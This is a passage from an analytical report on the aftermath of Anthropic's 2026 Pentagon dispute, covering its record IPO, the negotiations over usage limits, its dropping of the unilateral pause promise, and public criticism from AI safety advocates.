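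Investors also kept backing Anthropic. In late May, three months after the blacklisting, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). It went public in November and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares were priced at $83 and opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

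Anthropic's forecast assumed that every measure would stay in force, but the California court blocked most of them within a month. The company's growth therefore doesn't show that the forecast was exaggerated. It also doesn't show that the measures did no harm, because Anthropic might have grown faster without them.

The difference may have been small. In the spring, customers wanted more computing power from Anthropic than it could easily supply, according to the news aggregator Particle News. A company in that position can often replace a customer who leaves with one who is waiting. Growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter, still very fast for a company of this size, and Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown mainly to disappointing models and stronger competition from OpenAI. The dispute may also have brought in some business, since OpenAI faced a customer boycott over its own Pentagon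 deal, but nobody has published figures separating this from ordinary demand.

So the loss of particular contracts is documented. Serious damage to the whole company is unsupported, at least up to the end of November.

Anthropic still warns investors in its prospectus that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A prospectus is a poor guide to how likely these harms are, because companies list every risk they can think of, partly so that shareholders cannot complain later. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that government contractors routinely include warnings about policy changes.

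### Did Anthropic's limits move?

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions during negotiations with the Pentagon. This is a documented effect of the demand, but a fairly ordinary one, because suppliers often loosen their terms for a big customer. The two sides never signed a contract, so the looser terms may not have taken effect.

The threats and penalties of late February produced no known concession on the other two restrictions. If there was one, it is most likely in the draft contract of 4 March, which Michael thought was "very close" to acceptable. Someone must have changed position for him to write that, but the court did not say who in its account.

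In June 2026, Bloomberg interviewed Amodei about Claude's reported role in military targeting. He discussed an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International called an unlawful American strike that killed 156 people, including 120 children. In what might look like a retreat, Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, and that if it had, the use would not have violated Anthropic's red lines.

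This answer is uncomfortable, but it follows from terms Anthropic had defended all along. The ban on autonomous warfare never covered strikes that officers decide on themselves, however terrible the result, and Anthropic had told the court that it cannot see what the military does with Claude. The claim that pressure changed Anthropic's position on targeting is unsupported, though one could suspect Amodei of going easy on the Pentagon while hoping to win back its business.

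### The promise to pause

Anthropic did give up a different, older commitment that February. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out which safety measures it must have in place before it builds or releases more powerful models. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that unilateral promise in the version published on 24 February 2026.

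Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the less careful ones will lead the field and the world may be no safer. Other leading developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had adopted similar policies, but governments had not followed with the binding rules Anthropic had hoped for. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

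A reasonable reply is that the promise mattered only when it was hard to keep, and a company that will pause only if everyone else does has committed to little.

Anthropic's new policy doesn't appear to have been a response to Pentagon demands, although it came out the same day Hegseth met Amodei and gave him an ultimatum. Hegseth wanted to use the existing Claude without the two restrictions, and a promise about pausing future development didn't prevent that. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the negotiations in detail and mentions no request to change the policy. Amodei also publicly refused Hegseth's demand two days later, which makes it less likely that Anthropic meant the revision as a concession.

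The drafts would do much to settle the question. If Anthropic had already removed the promise in a version written before September 2025, when the Pentagon first asked for "all lawful uses", the Pentagon can't have been the cause. If Anthropic kept the promise until February and removed it after a call from an official, that would be strong evidence of a link. Board minutes or emails that mentioned the Pentagon would also help. Without any of these, a direct link is unsupported.

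An indirect link is plausible, because Anthropic bases its argument on the absence of rules that bind everyone, and the administration had spent the previous year opposing such rules. In that sense federal policy made the old promise harder to keep, but it would have done so even without the dispute over Claude. Anthropic also kept its position after the crisis ended. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow frontier model development unless the rest of the industry does the same.

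### Other developers and the chill on debate

The dates only partly support the idea that other developers gave in because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Before Anthropic was punished, OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses (January 2024) and Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons (February 2025). xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's terms before Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline.

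OpenAI offers better evidence of an effect, because its deal came together in the last days of February. OpenAI may have acted out of fear, but it may also have seen an opportunity, since its main rival had just lost a very large customer. Either motive would have led it to sign, so it is plausible but unproven that the pressure sped up the deal.

The opposite prediction, that punishing Anthropic would drive suppliers away from the government, has held up less well and is so far unsupported. No large AI developer is known to have stopped selling to the Pentagon because of what happened to Anthropic, though smaller firms may have quietly decided not to bid.

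Anthropic's supporters also told the courts that the measures would frighten people out of discussing the dangers of AI. In San Francisco, 38 employees of major AI companies wrote that the measures could "chill open deliberation" among the people who understand the technology best. Trade associations said their members feared being treated similarly without any findings or hearing.

The San Francisco judge agreed that such measures would deter an ordinary speaker, but that does not prove that anyone in particular kept quiet. The 38 employees spoke up, as did the hundreds at Google who wrote to their chief executive in April and OpenAI's management, which told the government that the designation was wrong. Most of these people faced less risk than a company would, since they signed as individuals or worked for firms that the Pentagon wanted as suppliers. The contractors spoke through their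 trade associations, which kept attention off individual companies. They may have done so out of fear, or because companies normally use trade associations this way.

Self-censorship is hard to document because people who decide not to publish something rarely say so. No good evidence of it has come out, such as a statement that a company drafted and then withdrew, an instruction to staff not to criticise the Pentagon, or a survey of researchers who had changed their plans. The dispute could plausibly have chilled debate, but it could also have led people to talk about military AI far more than they would have otherwise.

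Anthropic does not seem to have gone quiet. In its prospectus, the company warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Axios took the filing to mean that the company had "no plans of changing its behavior", according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). Axios also noted that the warning does not name Trump or his administration. Lawyers write prospectuses cautiously, so the omission may not mean much.

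### Pressure from the other direction

Anthropic also faced pressure from outside the government. On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused the company of warning the world about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised the company for the February decision on pausing. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

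Anthropic's own prospectus gives the accusation some support. In Mowshowitz's reading, the business plan centers on having AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic would presumably answer that a careful developer at the front is better than a careless one, the same argument it used for dropping the promise to pause.

The signatories included accelerationists, people who want AI to advance faster, who may have objected more to what they saw as hypocrisy than to the danger. But many were safety researchers, who thought Anthropic had given up too much. Nine months earlier, Trump had called it a "radical left" company for not conceding enough. There is no sign yet that the statement changed anything Anthropic does, and it evidently did not deter the investors who bought the company's shares the next morning.
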